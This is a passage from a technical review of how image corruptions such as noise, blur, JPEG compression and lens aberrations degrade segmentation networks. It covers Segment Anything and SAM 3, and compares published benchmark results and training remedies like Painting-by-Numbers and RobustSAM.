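*Practical Guidelines for Cell Segmentation Models Under Optical Aberrations in Microscopy* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an older study, covers only lens blur. It uses the wave-optics method to simulate four lens errors: astigmatism, coma, spherical aberration and trefoil. It varies the amplitude of each from 0.05 to 1.0 and scores the masks by average precision (AP).

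A Mask R-CNN network with a ResNet-50 backbone scored 41.4 AP on clean images of cell nuclei. Under all four errors, it scored between 34.4 and 35.6 at an amplitude of 0.2, and between 26.6 and 29.1 at 1.0. The strength of the error mattered far more than its type. The paper draws the same conclusion for a simpler version that does not combine several image scales, but the evidence is weaker there because, at full amplitude, that version scored 18.4 under spherical aberration and between 24.2 and 24.6 under the other three errors.

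At low amplitudes, the size of the drop depended on the backbone. With astigmatism of 0.05, the ResNet-50 version lost 3.5 points, while a version with a Swin Transformer backbone lost 0.6.

Cell shape also mattered. Peng and colleagues also tested Cellpose 2.0, a widely used program for outlining cells, on eight cell types under mixtures of lens errors. It gave satisfactory results for only two of the cell types, both round.

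PSF blur in the Cityscapes test belongs to the same family of lens errors, yet it lowered most networks' scores by about two points, while the strongest errors here lowered the ResNet-50 version's score by around a third. The small effect of PSF blur on Cityscapes therefore applies to the lens model Kamann and Rother used, at the strength they tested, and not to lens errors in general.

### What recurs across datasets

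The table below compares one network from each of the four studies that tested more than one family of distortions. Each figure is the percentage of the network's clean score that it kept under distortion, calculated from the published results. Distortion strengths and metrics differ between studies, so only the order within a column is meaningful.

| Corruption | Cityscapes, Xception-71 | VIPER, DeepLabv3+ | Camouflaged objects, SINet-v2 | Simulated brain scans, U-Net |
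|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 86.5 | not tested | 99.6 | 99.5 |
| Motion blur | 81.6 | not tested | 74.8 | 97.4 |
| Contrast | 74.7 | not tested | 99.3 | 39.8 |
| JPEG compression | 51.1 | 26.8 | 86.6 | 99.7 |
| Noise (impulse for VIPER, otherwise Gaussian) | 19.0 | 12.6 | 77.1 | 32.7 |

Noise does the most damage in three of the four columns and is a close second in the other. This is the most consistent result in the ranking, holding for street photographs, game graphics, wildlife pictures and simulated scans. Brightness changes are among the least damaging distortions wherever researchers tested them, although individual networks can be exceptions. ICNet's score on Cityscapes, for example, fell from 65.9 to 41.0.

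The other three corruptions rank differently from test to test. Motion blur is almost harmless on the brain scans but is the worst corruption for SINet-v2. JPEG compression destroys most of the segmentation on VIPER but has no visible effect on the scans. Contrast does little harm to SINet-v2 and great harm to U-Net, though the two tests use different functions to change it. Someone choosing a camera or a compression setting would have to test these corruptions on the images they plan to segment.

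Snow's place near the bottom comes from Cityscapes alone. The result is consistent across 12 networks, but all of them were tested with the same snow function on the same 500 frames. None of the other three studies in the table tested segmentation under snow. The closest substitute is Sayem's rain corruption, which lowered SINet-v2's score by 10 points, compared with 17 for noise and 18.5 for motion blur.

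## Which distortions hurt Segment Anything and other promptable models

In 2023, four research groups tested Segment Anything (SAM) on distorted images and disagreed about what harms it. Wang and colleagues identified motion blur, Gaussian noise and chromatic aberration as harmful. Qiao and colleagues found SAM fairly stable under everything except zoom blur. Huang, Cao and colleagues, in *On the Robustness of Segment Anything*, singled out blur in general. In *SAM Meets Robotic Surgery*, SAM lost accuracy under most of 18 corruptions and could hardly segment surgical instruments at severity 5. The groups used different distortion strengths, objects and accuracy measures, and much of the disagreement disappears once these are matched.

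### Nine datasets and fifteen distortions

Wang and colleagues ran the largest version of SAM, without further training, on nine datasets with about 156,000 images in total. They prompted it with points, a box or both, and applied each distortion at one strength. The table gives the average change from the clean images in per cent.

| Distortion | IoU | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | −17.4 | +9.0 | −19.2 |
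| Gaussian noise | −15.6 | +4.4 | −15.3 |
| Chromatic aberration | −14.5 | +2.7 | −12.4 |
| Salt-and-pepper (impulse) noise | −13.9 | +4.1 | −13.7 |
| Defocus blur | −13.4 | +7.2 | −13.3 |
| Radial distortion | −12.6 | −1.8 | −13.5 |
| Snow | −11.6 | +2.8 | −12.3 |
| Shot noise | −5.1 | +0.5 | −3.3 |
| JPEG compression | −5.0 | +0.6 | −1.1 |
| Elastic transformation | −2.8 | +1.6 | −1.8 |
| Contrast | −0.9 | −1.6 | +0.8 |
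| Fog | −0.7 | +1.8 | −1.8 |
| Saturation | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Gaussian blur | +0.1 | +2.4 | −0.9 |
| Brightness | +0.4 | −1.8 | +1.9 |

Seven distortions reduced IoU by 11 to 18 per cent, and the other eight reduced it by about 5 per cent or less. The gap between the two groups is clearer than the ranking within each. The paper's text lists chromatic aberration among the three worst distortions for precision, but its table ranks it sixth, behind salt-and-pepper noise, radial distortion and defocus blur.

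Under 11 of the 15 distortions, recall rises while precision falls, so SAM's masks tend to spread into the background. On chest X-rays, however, both fell when averaged over all distortions, recall from 86.8 to 71.5 per cent and precision from 85.6 to 74.3 per cent, so the masks also missed parts of the target. *RobustMedSAM* (2026) describes a similar pattern in other medical images, where SAM tends to break objects into fragments or cover too little of them.

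### How the settings shape this ranking

In a separate experiment on four of the datasets, Wang and colleagues applied five distortions at low, medium and high strength. On that scale, their main test used high strength for motion blur, Gaussian noise and chromatic aberration, the three distortions they call the most harmful, but only medium strength for brightness, which came out as harmless.

The main test's elastic transformation was even milder. By the usual recipe, it would move a typical pixel by 1.6 pixels, compared with 2.0 at the second experiment's "low" setting and 5.4 at its "high" one. SAM's small loss of 2.8 per cent is therefore weak evidence that it copes well with rippled images.

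Gaussian and defocus blur appear to be the same operation at two strengths. The parameter table lists a 15-pixel window for Gaussian blur, and a 35-pixel window with a σ of 10 pixels for defocus blur. It gives no σ for Gaussian blur, but the image-processing library OpenCV defaults to 2.6 pixels for a window of that size. If the team used that default, the same type of blur ranks both fifth and fourteenth.

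The 15-pixel colour shift used to simulate chromatic aberration is far wider than an ordinary lens fringe, and even the low setting shifts the colour by five pixels in each direction. SAM's loss of 14.5 per cent therefore reflects badly misaligned colours, and ordinary fringes would probably do much less damage.

Results also depend on the dataset. The next table gives each dataset's IoU, averaged over prompts and, for distorted images, over all fifteen distortions. The last column lists the three most harmful distortions, which the team picked by majority vote across four metrics.

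| Dataset | Clean IoU | Distorted IoU | Change | Most harmful distortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest from the air | 65.2 | 64.4 | −1.2% | Elastic, motion blur, defocus |
| Water bodies | 47.2 | 45.6 | −3.4% | Chromatic, motion blur, Gaussian noise |
| Roads | 12.6 | 9.0 | −28.6% | Radial, Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper |
| Breast ultrasound | 66.5 | 64.4 | −3.2% | Radial, motion blur, defocus |
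| Chest X-ray | 73.5 | 57.4 | −21.9% | Salt-and-pepper, defocus, motion blur |
| Fish | 90.8 | 89.2 | −1.8% | Chromatic, radial, motion blur |
| Fire | 16.5 | 15.3 | −7.3% | Chromatic, salt-and-pepper, motion blur |
| Cracks | 10.9 | 11.1 | +1.8% | Gaussian noise, elastic, motion blur |
| TikTok dancers | 92.7 | 90.5 | −2.4% | Chromatic, motion blur, radial |

The nine percentage changes average −7.5 per cent, close to the −7.6 average of the fifteen IoU changes in the first table. This suggests that the team computed a percentage for each dataset and weighted all nine equally, so the 110 pictures of fire count as much as the 100,000 of dancers. Roads and chest X-rays account for about three quarters of the total loss. The average loss on the other seven datasets is 2.5 per cent.

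Percentages also exaggerate changes in poor scores. On roads, SAM's IoU fell by only 3.6 points, from 12.6 to 9.0. If Gaussian noise had lowered it to 5.0, that one dataset would account for 6.7 of the 15.6 percentage points in the noise row. The loss on chest X-rays matters more in practice, because SAM started from a useful 73.5 and lost 16 points.

Motion blur is arguably the most harmful distortion, since it is among the three worst on eight of the nine datasets. Gaussian noise, second in the average, is among the three worst on only three datasets. Chromatic aberration is among the three worst on four datasets, but among the three least harmful on cracks.

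Wang and colleagues also treat the spread of scores across datasets, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean, as a sign of instability. This spread is 57.9 per cent under a change of brightness and 66.2 per cent under salt-and-pepper noise. But the clean scores in the table already have a spread of about 58 per cent, so most of it comes from the datasets rather than the distortions.

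### Zoom blur, the distortion that study left out

Huang and colleagues applied all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, including zoom blur, at five severity levels to 11,186 pictures from SA-1B, SAM's own training set, and 200 driving scenes from KITTI, which has human labels. For each picture they chose an annotated mask at random, clicked a random point inside it and kept whichever of SAM's candidate masks best matched the annotated one. This keeps a harmless switch between a shirt and its wearer from counting as an error, but a user who sees only the top-ranked mask would often get a worse one.

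They conclude that SAM has "remarkable robustness" except under blur. However, their main metric understates the damage because it averages the object's IoU with the background's. The background fills most of the picture and its IoU stays close to 100 per cent, so averaging roughly halves every drop in the object's IoU. At severity 5, motion blur lowered this average on SA-1B from 95.5 to 80.4, while the object's own IoU fell from 91.1 to 61.2.

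The table below shows the object's IoU at severity 5 as a percentage of its IoU on clean images. The last column gives Qiao and colleagues' results for "everything" mode, scored against SAM's own output on clean images.

| Corruption | Click, SA-1B | Click, KITTI | "Everything" mode, SA-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom blur | 32.1 | 64.2 | 37.4 |
| Motion blur | 67.2 | 70.5 | 70.7 |
| Defocus blur | 75.7 | 73.2 | 74.5 |
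| Frosted glass | 76.5 | 71.5 | 69.0 |
| Snow | 80.9 | 90.5 | 69.5 |
| Contrast | 81.8 | 89.3 | 67.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 82.5 | 84.2 | 73.1 |
| JPEG compression | 88.9 | 85.5 | 67.9 |
| Brightness | 94.5 | 100.4 | 81.7 |
| Fog | 96.5 | 98.5 | 83.3 |
| Pixelation | 97.4 | 94.4 | 88.4 |

Zoom blur does the most damage in every column. On SA-1B, most of the damage occurs at the mildest level, where the object's IoU falls from 91.1 to 37.6. At severity 5 it is 29.2. Some of this loss comes from scoring against a mask made from the clean picture, because even a perfect outline of the zoom-blurred object can match that mask poorly. Picture size also adds to the loss, because zoom streaks grow in proportion to the picture and the other blurs do not.

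With a click, the four blurs do more damage than any other corruption on both datasets. In "everything" mode, only zoom blur does clearly more damage than the rest, and contrast and JPEG compression do slightly more than frosted glass or motion blur. In this mode SAM places a grid of clicks itself and discards masks it rates as unreliable. A distortion that lowers those ratings could remove whole objects from the output, which may explain why JPEG compression reduces performance by 32 per cent here but only 11 per cent with a click on a known object.

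Model size also matters under JPEG compression. In the test by Qiao and colleagues, the largest SAM scored 67.9 at severity 5 and the smallest scored 55.9. Under zoom blur, all three sizes scored between 35 and 38.

Software differences may explain why two studies got different results for SAM under elastic transformation. Qiao and colleagues found SAM least stable at levels 1 and 2, the lowest severities, where the original ImageNet-C code moves the picture most. Huang and colleagues found that the object's IoU on SA-1B fell steadily from 88.9 at level 1 to 83.3 at level 5. They probably used another version of the function, since such a large displacement at the lowest levels should have reduced their scores there too.

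### Where the results agree

Some settings in the nine-dataset study are close to ImageNet-C levels, so their results can be compared directly with the click-prompt results on SA-1B and KITTI. The figures are percentage changes in object IoU.

| Distortion | Nearest level | Nine datasets | SA-1B | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 5 | −15.6 | −17.5 | −15.8 |
| Impulse noise | 4 | −13.9 | −11.5 | −9.6 |
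| JPEG compression | 3 | −5.0 | −3.9 | −5.5 |

For these three distortions, the results are within about four points of each other, even though the tests used different images, prompts and reference masks. This is good evidence that the results reflect how SAM behaves in general and not just the design of one test.

Blur fits this pattern less well. The defocus kernel that Wang and colleagues list is about twice as wide as the one at level 5 of ImageNet-C, yet it reduced SAM's IoU by 13.4 per cent, compared with 24.3 per cent on SA-1B and 26.8 per cent on KITTI. Object size is a likely reason. Huang and colleagues repeated the KITTI test twice, first with clicks only on the larger half of the masks in each picture, then with clicks only on the smaller half. The table shows how many points their average of object and background IoU fell at severity 5.

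| Corruption | Larger objects | Smaller objects |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom blur | 9.3 | 16.5 |
| Motion blur | 3.9 | 16.4 |
| Defocus blur | 3.7 | 15.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 4.1 | 6.7 |
| JPEG compression | 5.6 | 5.8 |

Motion and defocus blur lower scores by about four times as many points on small objects as on large ones, while JPEG compression harms both about equally. On large objects, Gaussian noise does slightly more damage than either blur. Blur would therefore look mild on a dataset of fish or dancers, where one subject often fills much of the frame, and severe on one of streets full of distant cars. Kamann and Rother found that lens blur also hurts fixed-class networks more on small objects.

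### Is SAM more robust than a fixed-class network?

SAM loses surprisingly little under noise compared with older networks. In the Cityscapes baseline, Xception-71 kept 19 per cent of its clean score under Gaussian noise, even with the two strongest levels left out. SAM, prompted with a click, kept 84 per cent on KITTI at the strongest level. SAM had a much easier task, though, because it did not have to classify what it segmented, the click showed it where to look, and the evaluators picked its best mask.

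Prompts are probably not the whole explanation. *Robustness Analysis on Foundational Segmentation Models* includes two versions of Mask2Former, which takes no prompts. On COCO, the version with a ResNet-50 backbone kept 43 per cent of its clean score under impulse noise and 46 per cent under snow. The version with Swin-L, a large transformer, kept 86 and 83 per cent. The gap was narrower under zoom blur, where they kept 69 and 83 per cent. Zoom blur was the sixth most damaging of the 17 corruptions for the ResNet-50 version, but tied with snow as the worst for the Swin-L version. Changing the backbone can prevent most of the loss under noise and make the ranking of corruptions more like SAM's.

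Fog and low contrast also do little harm to SAM's outlines. *Do Instance Priors Help Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation?* (2026) prompted SAM with points taken from coarse Cityscapes masks. SAM's F1 score, which for a single mask is the same as Dice, was 74.7 on clean images, 73.6 in the thickest fog and 71.7 at the lowest contrast. By comparison, Xception-71 kept about four fifths of its mIoU in fog and three quarters under reduced contrast, averaged over the severity levels. The points again gave SAM each object's location, so it did not have to find the objects itself.

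Missing patches produce a similar contrast between SAM and DeepLabv3+. Qiao and colleagues replaced random patches of the picture with noise and compared SAM's mask for a click with its mask on the clean picture. The overlap was 89 per cent with a tenth of the picture replaced, 61 per cent with two fifths and 23 per cent with four fifths. On VIPER, a DeepLabv3+ network lost 85 per cent of its mIoU when a tenth of the blocks were blacked out. The two tests used patches of different size and content. The SAM figures are also noisy, since replacing a fifth of the picture gave a higher overlap than replacing a tenth.

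### Points, boxes or both

Wang and colleagues also compared prompts, averaging over all nine datasets and all fifteen distortions.

| Prompt | Clean IoU | Distorted IoU | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 49.7 | 46.2 | −7.1% |
| Box | 53.6 | 49.2 | −8.1% |
| Points and box | 55.4 | 52.2 | −5.7% |

Prompting SAM with both points and boxes gave the highest score and the smallest loss under distortion. The choice of prompt affected the score more than the average distortion did. SAM scored higher on distorted pictures with both prompts than on clean pictures with points alone. Boxes gave better masks than points but lost slightly more under distortion. That difference doesn't support a general rule, because it is only one percentage point and the team used a single point prompt for some datasets and several for others.

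Combining prompts helped in all six groups of distortions, including noise and compression, but boxes alone worked best on the forest, fish and fire datasets. The prompts came from human-annotated masks, which show an object's edges even when the distortion hides them. A person drawing a box around a blurred object would place it less accurately, so the benefit may be smaller in real use.

A box does not guarantee a good result either. The surgical test used boxes throughout, and SAM still did badly under most corruptions at severity 5. Points can fail completely with a model not suited to them. *RobustMedSAM* found that MedSAM, a version of SAM adapted to medical images, consistently failed when prompted with points. The paper's own model improved quickly as points were added, but gained little after the third.

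### Text prompts and SAM 3

There seem to be few published corruption rankings for SAM 2. *Towards Any-Quality Image Segmentation via Generative and Adaptive Latent Space Enhancement* (2026) names noise, blur and bad weather as weaknesses of the original SAM, not of SAM 2. More figures exist for SAM 3, but most come from systems that give it a list of class names and combine its outputs into a map with one label per pixel.

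Tran and Shen explain how this works in *ActiveSAM* (2026). SAM 3 handles each class name separately. It estimates how likely the class is to appear anywhere in the picture, which gives a presence score q, and it produces two maps of where the class might be, one for individual objects and one for the class as a whole. At each pixel p, the class receives the score

S(p) = q · max( S_object(p), S_class(p) )

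and in the simplest version the pixel goes to the class with the highest score. A click avoids the presence score, because the user has already found the object. With a text prompt, a distortion that lowers q weakens the class across the entire picture, even where its outline is still clear. To save time, Tran and Shen drop any class whose q is below a threshold before drawing its mask, so in their system a small fall in q can remove a class altogether.

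They also tested noise, blur, JPEG compression and fog. Their system was the most accurate of those compared. Methods based on CLIP, an older model that matches pictures with text, lost much of their accuracy.

The most detailed ranking of corruptions for SAM 3 comes from RS-OVSS-C, a benchmark of aerial and satellite images introduced in *ROSE-SAM3*. The benchmark applies six corruptions, each at one strength, to eight datasets. The table gives the average mIoU of three systems. SegEarth-OV3 prompts SAM 3 with class names, the paper's own system adds descriptions, and RSCLIP uses CLIP without SAM.

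| Corruption | SegEarth-OV3 | SAM 3 with added descriptions | RSCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 53.8 | 57.3 | 40.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 48.4 | 52.4 | 34.0 |
| Motion blur | 51.7 | 54.4 | 36.0 |
| Stripes | 52.1 | 54.2 | 36.0 |
| Fog | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.7 |
| Downsampling | 52.7 | 55.5 | 36.9 |
| Shadow | 53.4 | 55.8 | 34.8 |

Gaussian noise did the most damage to all seven systems in the benchmark. It lowered the scores of the two SAM 3 systems in the table by about 10 and 9 per cent relative to their clean scores, and RSCLIP's by 15 per cent. The effects of the other five corruptions on SegEarth-OV3 are within two points of each other, too close for their order to mean much.

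This result does not show that noise has replaced blur as the main weakness of promptable models, because RS-OVSS-C includes neither zoom nor defocus blur, and a longer motion blur might well have done more damage than noise. Aerial pictures also differ from the photographs in SA-1B, and the documentation for SAM 3 by Carion and colleagues recommends extra training for specialised subjects. None of these studies compared the two kinds of prompt fairly, which would mean testing SAM 3 with a click and, separately, with a class name on the same distorted pictures.

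The clean row also calls for caution, because ActiveSAM, another model in the benchmark, averaged 50.0 on the corrupted images but 47.9 on the clean ones. The six corruptions are unlikely to have improved its score by two points, so the clean and corrupted runs may have used different settings. The order of the corruptions does not depend on the clean scores.

The wording of the prompt also affects the results. *ROSE-SAM3* adds up to two descriptions per class, which it chooses by running SAM 3 on unlabelled clean images. On four of the datasets, this raised the average mIoU under corruption from 52.0 to 55.1, with the largest gain under Gaussian noise (3.6 points) and the smallest under fog (2.5). But the descriptions help nearly as much on clean images, so they recover little of the score lost to distortion. On Vaihingen, a set of aerial photographs, the gain was 4.5 points on clean images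 and 5.2 on corrupted ones, and on OpenEarthMap it was 1.3 and 1.4.

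## Why these distortions do damage, and what training on them changes

Noise severely degrades the output of most older fixed-class networks, while SAM is fairly robust to noise and degrades more under blur. A good explanation should account for both results and predict which changes to a network's design or training will help. Researchers have tried enough of these changes to test the main explanations.

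### The texture explanation

Kamann and Rother suggest that distortions do more damage when they destroy texture, the fine surface pattern that distinguishes brick from asphalt. They build on Geirhos and colleagues (2019), who found that networks trained on ImageNet classify photographs more by local texture than by an object's overall shape. Noise, snow, frost and JPEG compression destroy texture, whereas blur, brightness, contrast and geometric distortion preserve at least some of it. Networks that rely on texture should therefore do worst under the first group, and in Kamann and Rother's results they generally do.

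The weak step is sorting corruptions by whether they preserve texture, which explains little if a corruption can go on either list. Blur removes fine texture too, and Kamann and Rother themselves describe it as a loss of fine detail. Contrast is also hard to place. Kamann, Güssefeld and colleagues (2020) write in *Increasing the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models with Painting-by-Numbers* that reduced contrast strongly corrupts texture, but the earlier paper lists it among the changes that preserve texture.

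The 2020 paper tests this more directly. The team altered one class at a time in the Cityscapes validation images, left the rest of each picture unchanged, and measured recall for the altered class. They used a DeepLabv3+ network with a ResNet-50 backbone, trained only on ordinary photographs. The table gives recall in per cent.

| Change to the class | Road | Building | Person | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
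| None | 98.8 | 96.6 | 91.5 | 97.6 |
| Flat average colour | 92.7 | 88.9 | 73.4 | 24.5 |
| Severe blur | 94.6 | 89.3 | 55.4 | 56.7 |
| Severe noise | 5.8 | 95.0 | 8.1 | 4.5 |

When a flat colour replaces all texture, the network misses three quarters of the car pixels. The score for bicycles falls from 88.7 to 0.9, while the score for road barely drops and the score for people drops only moderately. The network therefore relies on texture much more for some classes than for others.

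Noise does far more damage than removing the texture altogether. The network still finds 93 per cent of a road painted in one flat colour, but only 6 per cent of a noisy one, so a lack of texture cannot explain why it fails on noisy roads. Noise seems to do harm mainly by adding a false texture, a busy pattern on every surface that the network has learned to associate with buildings. Recall for noisy buildings stays at 95 per cent, and in the paper's example pictures the network labels large parts of a noisy road as building.

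This would also help to explain SAM's resistance to noise. When a user clicks on a road, SAM only outlines it, so it cannot mislabel the road as a building. But the lack of class names can't be the whole reason, because the Swin-L version of Mask2Former assigns classes and also performs well under noise. For text prompts, *ROSE-SAM3* suggests that its added descriptions helped most under noise because they provide clues to an object's class when its local appearance is unreliable, though the paper acknowledges that its benchmark does not isolate this cause.

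### What noise adds and what blur removes

Another way to explain the damage is to describe an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine, and examine how a distortion changes each one. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trace the use of this approach for corruptions to Yin and colleagues (2019). They also cite a large evaluation by Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) in which several explanations based on a network's biases failed to hold.

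Gaussian blur weakens fine patterns and leaves broad ones almost untouched. The share of its contrast that a pattern of wavelength L keeps is:

exp(−2π²σ² / L²)

Gaussian blur at level 3 of ImageNet-C, where σ is 3 pixels, leaves 17 per cent of the contrast in a pattern that repeats every 10 pixels and 90 per cent in one that repeats every 40 pixels.

Gaussian noise adds random patterns at all wavelengths. Fine patterns in ordinary photographs are usually faint, so the noise hides them first. Broad patterns remain visible because the noise averages out over an area. At level 3, its standard deviation is 46 on the 255-step scale for a single pixel, but only about 6 for the average of an 8 by 8 block.

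Broad shapes therefore survive both distortions. At fine scales, blur weakens the signal a network receives, while noise adds a strong but false one. This explains the difference between noise and blur better than the idea that one destroys texture and the other preserves it. It also fits JPEG compression, which removes fine detail and adds false edges. It explains snow less well, since snow adds flakes and streaks of many sizes while hiding parts of the scene.

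### Outlines and small objects

Blur softens the outlines of large objects and can make small ones disappear. Defocus blur with a radius of 10 pixels turns a sharp edge into a ramp 20 pixels wide. The middle of a bus keeps its full contrast with the background, but a post 4 pixels wide keeps only about a quarter, because three quarters of the light at its centre now comes from either side.

This fits the missed pedestrians in Kamann and Rother's lens-blur test and SAM's much larger losses on small objects under motion and defocus blur. *On the Design of Privacy-Aware Cameras* (Carvalho, Ennaffi and colleagues, 2022) also reports that blur damaged object boundaries and led to missed details in Cityscapes scenes.

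Blur ranks higher among the distortions that harm SAM than among those that harm older fixed-class networks, possibly because a user's click makes up for much of the difficulty of identifying an object but does not restore a blurred outline. Comparing SAM with those networks cannot confirm this explanation, because SAM also differs in its design and its very large training set.

### Changing the network's design

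Experiments that change one part of a network at a time provide better evidence. Kamann and Rother removed or replaced individual parts of DeepLabv3+ and retrained it on clean images. The table gives mIoU on Cityscapes with the Xception-71 backbone, averaged over severity levels (only the mildest three for noise).

| Version | Clean | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete network | 78.6 | 14.9 | 60.9 | 40.2 |
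| Without atrous convolutions | 77.9 | 7.7 | 57.9 | 40.7 |
| With Dense Prediction Cell | 78.8 | 7.3 | 59.4 | 32.0 |
| With global average pooling | 78.6 | 9.7 | 61.7 | 40.6 |
| Without multi-scale module | 73.9 | 18.5 | 59.5 | 39.9 |

Kamann and Rother argue that atrous convolutions should help against blur because neighbouring pixels in a blurred image are nearly identical, so a filter that skips some of them takes in more information. But removing these filters lowers the score by only 3 points under defocus blur and halves it under noise, an effect their argument doesn't cover.

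Chance differences between training runs may also explain part of the blur result. When Kamann and colleagues retrained what appears to be the same complete network for the 2020 paper, it scored 58.5 under defocus blur, 2.4 points lower than before. The evidence for an effect on noise is stronger. At the mildest level of Gaussian noise, removing atrous convolutions lowered mIoU by 12.2 points with Xception-71, 10.8 with ResNet-101 and 8.0 with ResNet-50.

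The Dense Prediction Cell is an alternative to the module that combines information at several scales. An automated search selected its design for high scores on clean images. Replacing the original module with it raises the clean score slightly, but halves the score under Gaussian noise and lowers the score under impulse noise from 10.8 to 2.8. Kamann and Rother infer that the search overfitted to clean images. Adding global average pooling, which feeds each feature's average over the whole image into the network, leaves the clean score unchanged but lowers the noise score by a third.

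Removing the multi-scale module altogether raises the noise score to 18.5 but lowers the score on clean images by nearly 5 points. On PASCAL VOC, however, the same change increased Xception-71's degradation under noise by 23 per cent. On ADE20K, none of the changes made much difference to robustness on average. Kamann and Rother suggest that design matters more when a network already performs well, and DeepLabv3+ scored at most 42.5 on clean ADE20K images. Their findings about individual parts of the network are therefore most reliable for street scenes.

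### Making texture unreliable

If reliance on texture is the problem, training a network to rely more on shape should help. Painting-by-Numbers, the method that Kamann and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this with the dataset's own masks. It fills each class in a mask with a random colour and blends the result with the photograph:

blended image = α · coloured mask + (1 − α) · photograph

Half of the images in each training batch get this treatment, with α drawn at random from a range such as 0.70 to 0.99. The painted surfaces have little texture and meaningless colours, so the network has to learn more from outlines. When α was fixed at 1, which leaves no trace of the photograph, the network learned to segment both photographs and coloured masks but became no more robust.

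The next table gives mIoU on Cityscapes for DeepLabv3+ with the Xception-41 backbone. The noise scores exclude the strongest levels, using a different rule from the earlier study.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Painting-by-Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 77.8 | 78.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 27.9 | 46.9 |
| Saturation | 51.7 | 68.8 |
| Brightness | 63.6 | 73.4 |
| Fog | 57.6 | 65.7 |
| Frost | 20.6 | 28.2 |
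| Motion blur | 61.6 | 65.5 |
| Snow | 18.2 | 19.3 |
| Defocus blur | 54.9 | 54.2 |
| JPEG compression | 38.5 | 15.7 |

The gain under noise is large for a method that never adds noise to the training images. But the team chose the range of α by testing on Gaussian noise, so the noise result is not a fully independent test.

The other rows fit the texture explanation poorly. If it were right, scores should clearly improve under snow and JPEG compression, but the snow score barely improves and the JPEG score falls by more than half. JPEG scores fell for all five backbones in the paper. Scores improve a great deal under saturation and brightness changes, even though these leave much of the texture intact, probably because training on random colours makes the network rely less on colour.

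Kamann and colleagues attribute the failures to boundaries. Blur smears the outlines that the network now depends on, and JPEG compression damages them and adds false ones. Their one-class test supports this for blur. The surroundings of the altered class stayed sharp, so its outline probably did too, and Painting-by-Numbers raised recall for blurred cars from 56.7 to 71.9 per cent. The benefit disappeared when defocus blur covered the whole picture. Even in the one-class test, though, shape training lowered recall for blurred road, which has no characteristic shape for the network to use, from 94.6 to 49.3 per cent.

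### Training on the distortions themselves

The simplest remedy is to train on distorted images. Carvalho and colleagues wanted a camera whose pictures would be too blurred to reveal number plates but still good enough for segmentation. They used the depth measurements in Cityscapes to blur its images as if the lens were focused 400 metres away, which blurs nearby objects most. They then trained the DeepLabv3 network from scratch on different versions of the images.

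| Training images | mIoU, sharp colour | mIoU, blurred colour |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp colour | 64.9 | 48.9 |
| Blurred colour | 40.1 | 61.1 |
| Sharp greyscale | 61.5 | 37.1 |

Training on blurred images recovers most of the loss from blur, so these images still contain most of the information the task requires. But the network then scores 25 points lower on sharp images than one trained on them. Vasiljevic and colleagues avoided most of this loss by training on a mixture of sharp and blurred images. The greyscale row shows that changing the training images can have side effects. A network trained without colour does well on sharp colour images, but much worse on blurred ones than the network trained in colour.

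Retraining is riskier for a promptable model, because it can destroy the general ability that makes the model useful. *RobustSAM* (Chen, Vong and colleagues) therefore leaves SAM's own parameters unchanged and trains only some added modules and the token from which SAM computes its mask. It trains the new model on images with 15 kinds of synthetic degradation, pushing the model's internal features towards those the original SAM produces from the clean versions.

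One of the added modules splits the features into wave patterns of different frequencies and separates each pattern's strength (amplitude) from its position (phase). It filters the amplitudes to remove signs of degradation and keeps the phases, because they carry most of the structure.

The team tested RobustSAM on real driving scenes and low-light photographs. With point prompts, SAM's IoU was 30.6 per cent and RobustSAM's was 37.2. Retraining all of SAM on the degraded images lowered its IoU to 18.7, so freezing it was sound. Adding the frequency filter raised IoU only from 34.6 to 35.4, so it accounts for little of the gain. With box prompts the improvement was small, from 88.1 to 89.6. The paper also reports a Dice score of 89.3 per cent for RobustSAM with point prompts. This must be a mistake if both scores are averages over the same masks, because an average IoU of 37.2 per cent allows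 an average Dice of at most 54.2.

On three synthetically degraded datasets that the model had not seen in training, RobustSAM's IoU was 2.1 points higher than SAM's on degraded images and 2.3 points higher on clean ones. The higher scores matter to a user, but distortion lowers RobustSAM's IoU about as much as SAM's, so these results show no gain in robustness.

*Suppress and Diversify* takes a different approach and looks for the parts of a network that distortion disturbs least. Yang and colleagues divide the change in a filter's output by the change in the picture:

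D = ‖z − z′‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here x and x′ are the clean and distorted images, and z and z′ are the filter's outputs for them. In a ResNet-18 classifier, the share of outputs with a low D shrank from layer to layer under both noise and fog, so small early disturbances appear to grow as they pass through the network. The classifier lost less accuracy under corruption when the team switched off the more sensitive half of the first-stage filters than when they switched off the more stable half.

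During the first part of training, their method compares those early filters' outputs for clean and distorted images and selects a stable set. It then keeps the most stable half of this set and replaces the others with flipped, transposed and reshuffled copies of that half. Training then continues as usual. The finished network is no larger or slower than before.

The method raised the mIoU of eight networks on corrupted Cityscapes images by 2.3 to 6.3 points. Mask2Former gained the most, from 40.8 to 47.1. All eight lost accuracy on clean images, by 0.3 to 2.0 points, and Mask2Former also lost the most. On ACDC's images of real fog, night, rain and snow, the average change for six of the networks ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 3.8.

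### Gains that depend on resemblance

Benchmark rules forbid training on the test corruptions, but a training method can produce similar distortions without breaking those rules. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie give an example from image classification in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021). They trained classifiers on pictures made by overlaying shifted, sheared or rotated copies of an image. None of the training sets contained motion blur, but the classifiers became much better at classifying motion-blurred pictures. Overlaid, shifted copies of a picture look like blur, so the classifiers had in effect trained on something close to the test corruption. Training with colour changes gave no such benefit.

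To measure this resemblance, they used a classifier's internal features. If f(t) is the average change in those features when a transformation t alters a picture, the distance between a set A of augmentations and a corruption c is:

d = min over a in A of ‖ f(a) − average of f(c) ‖

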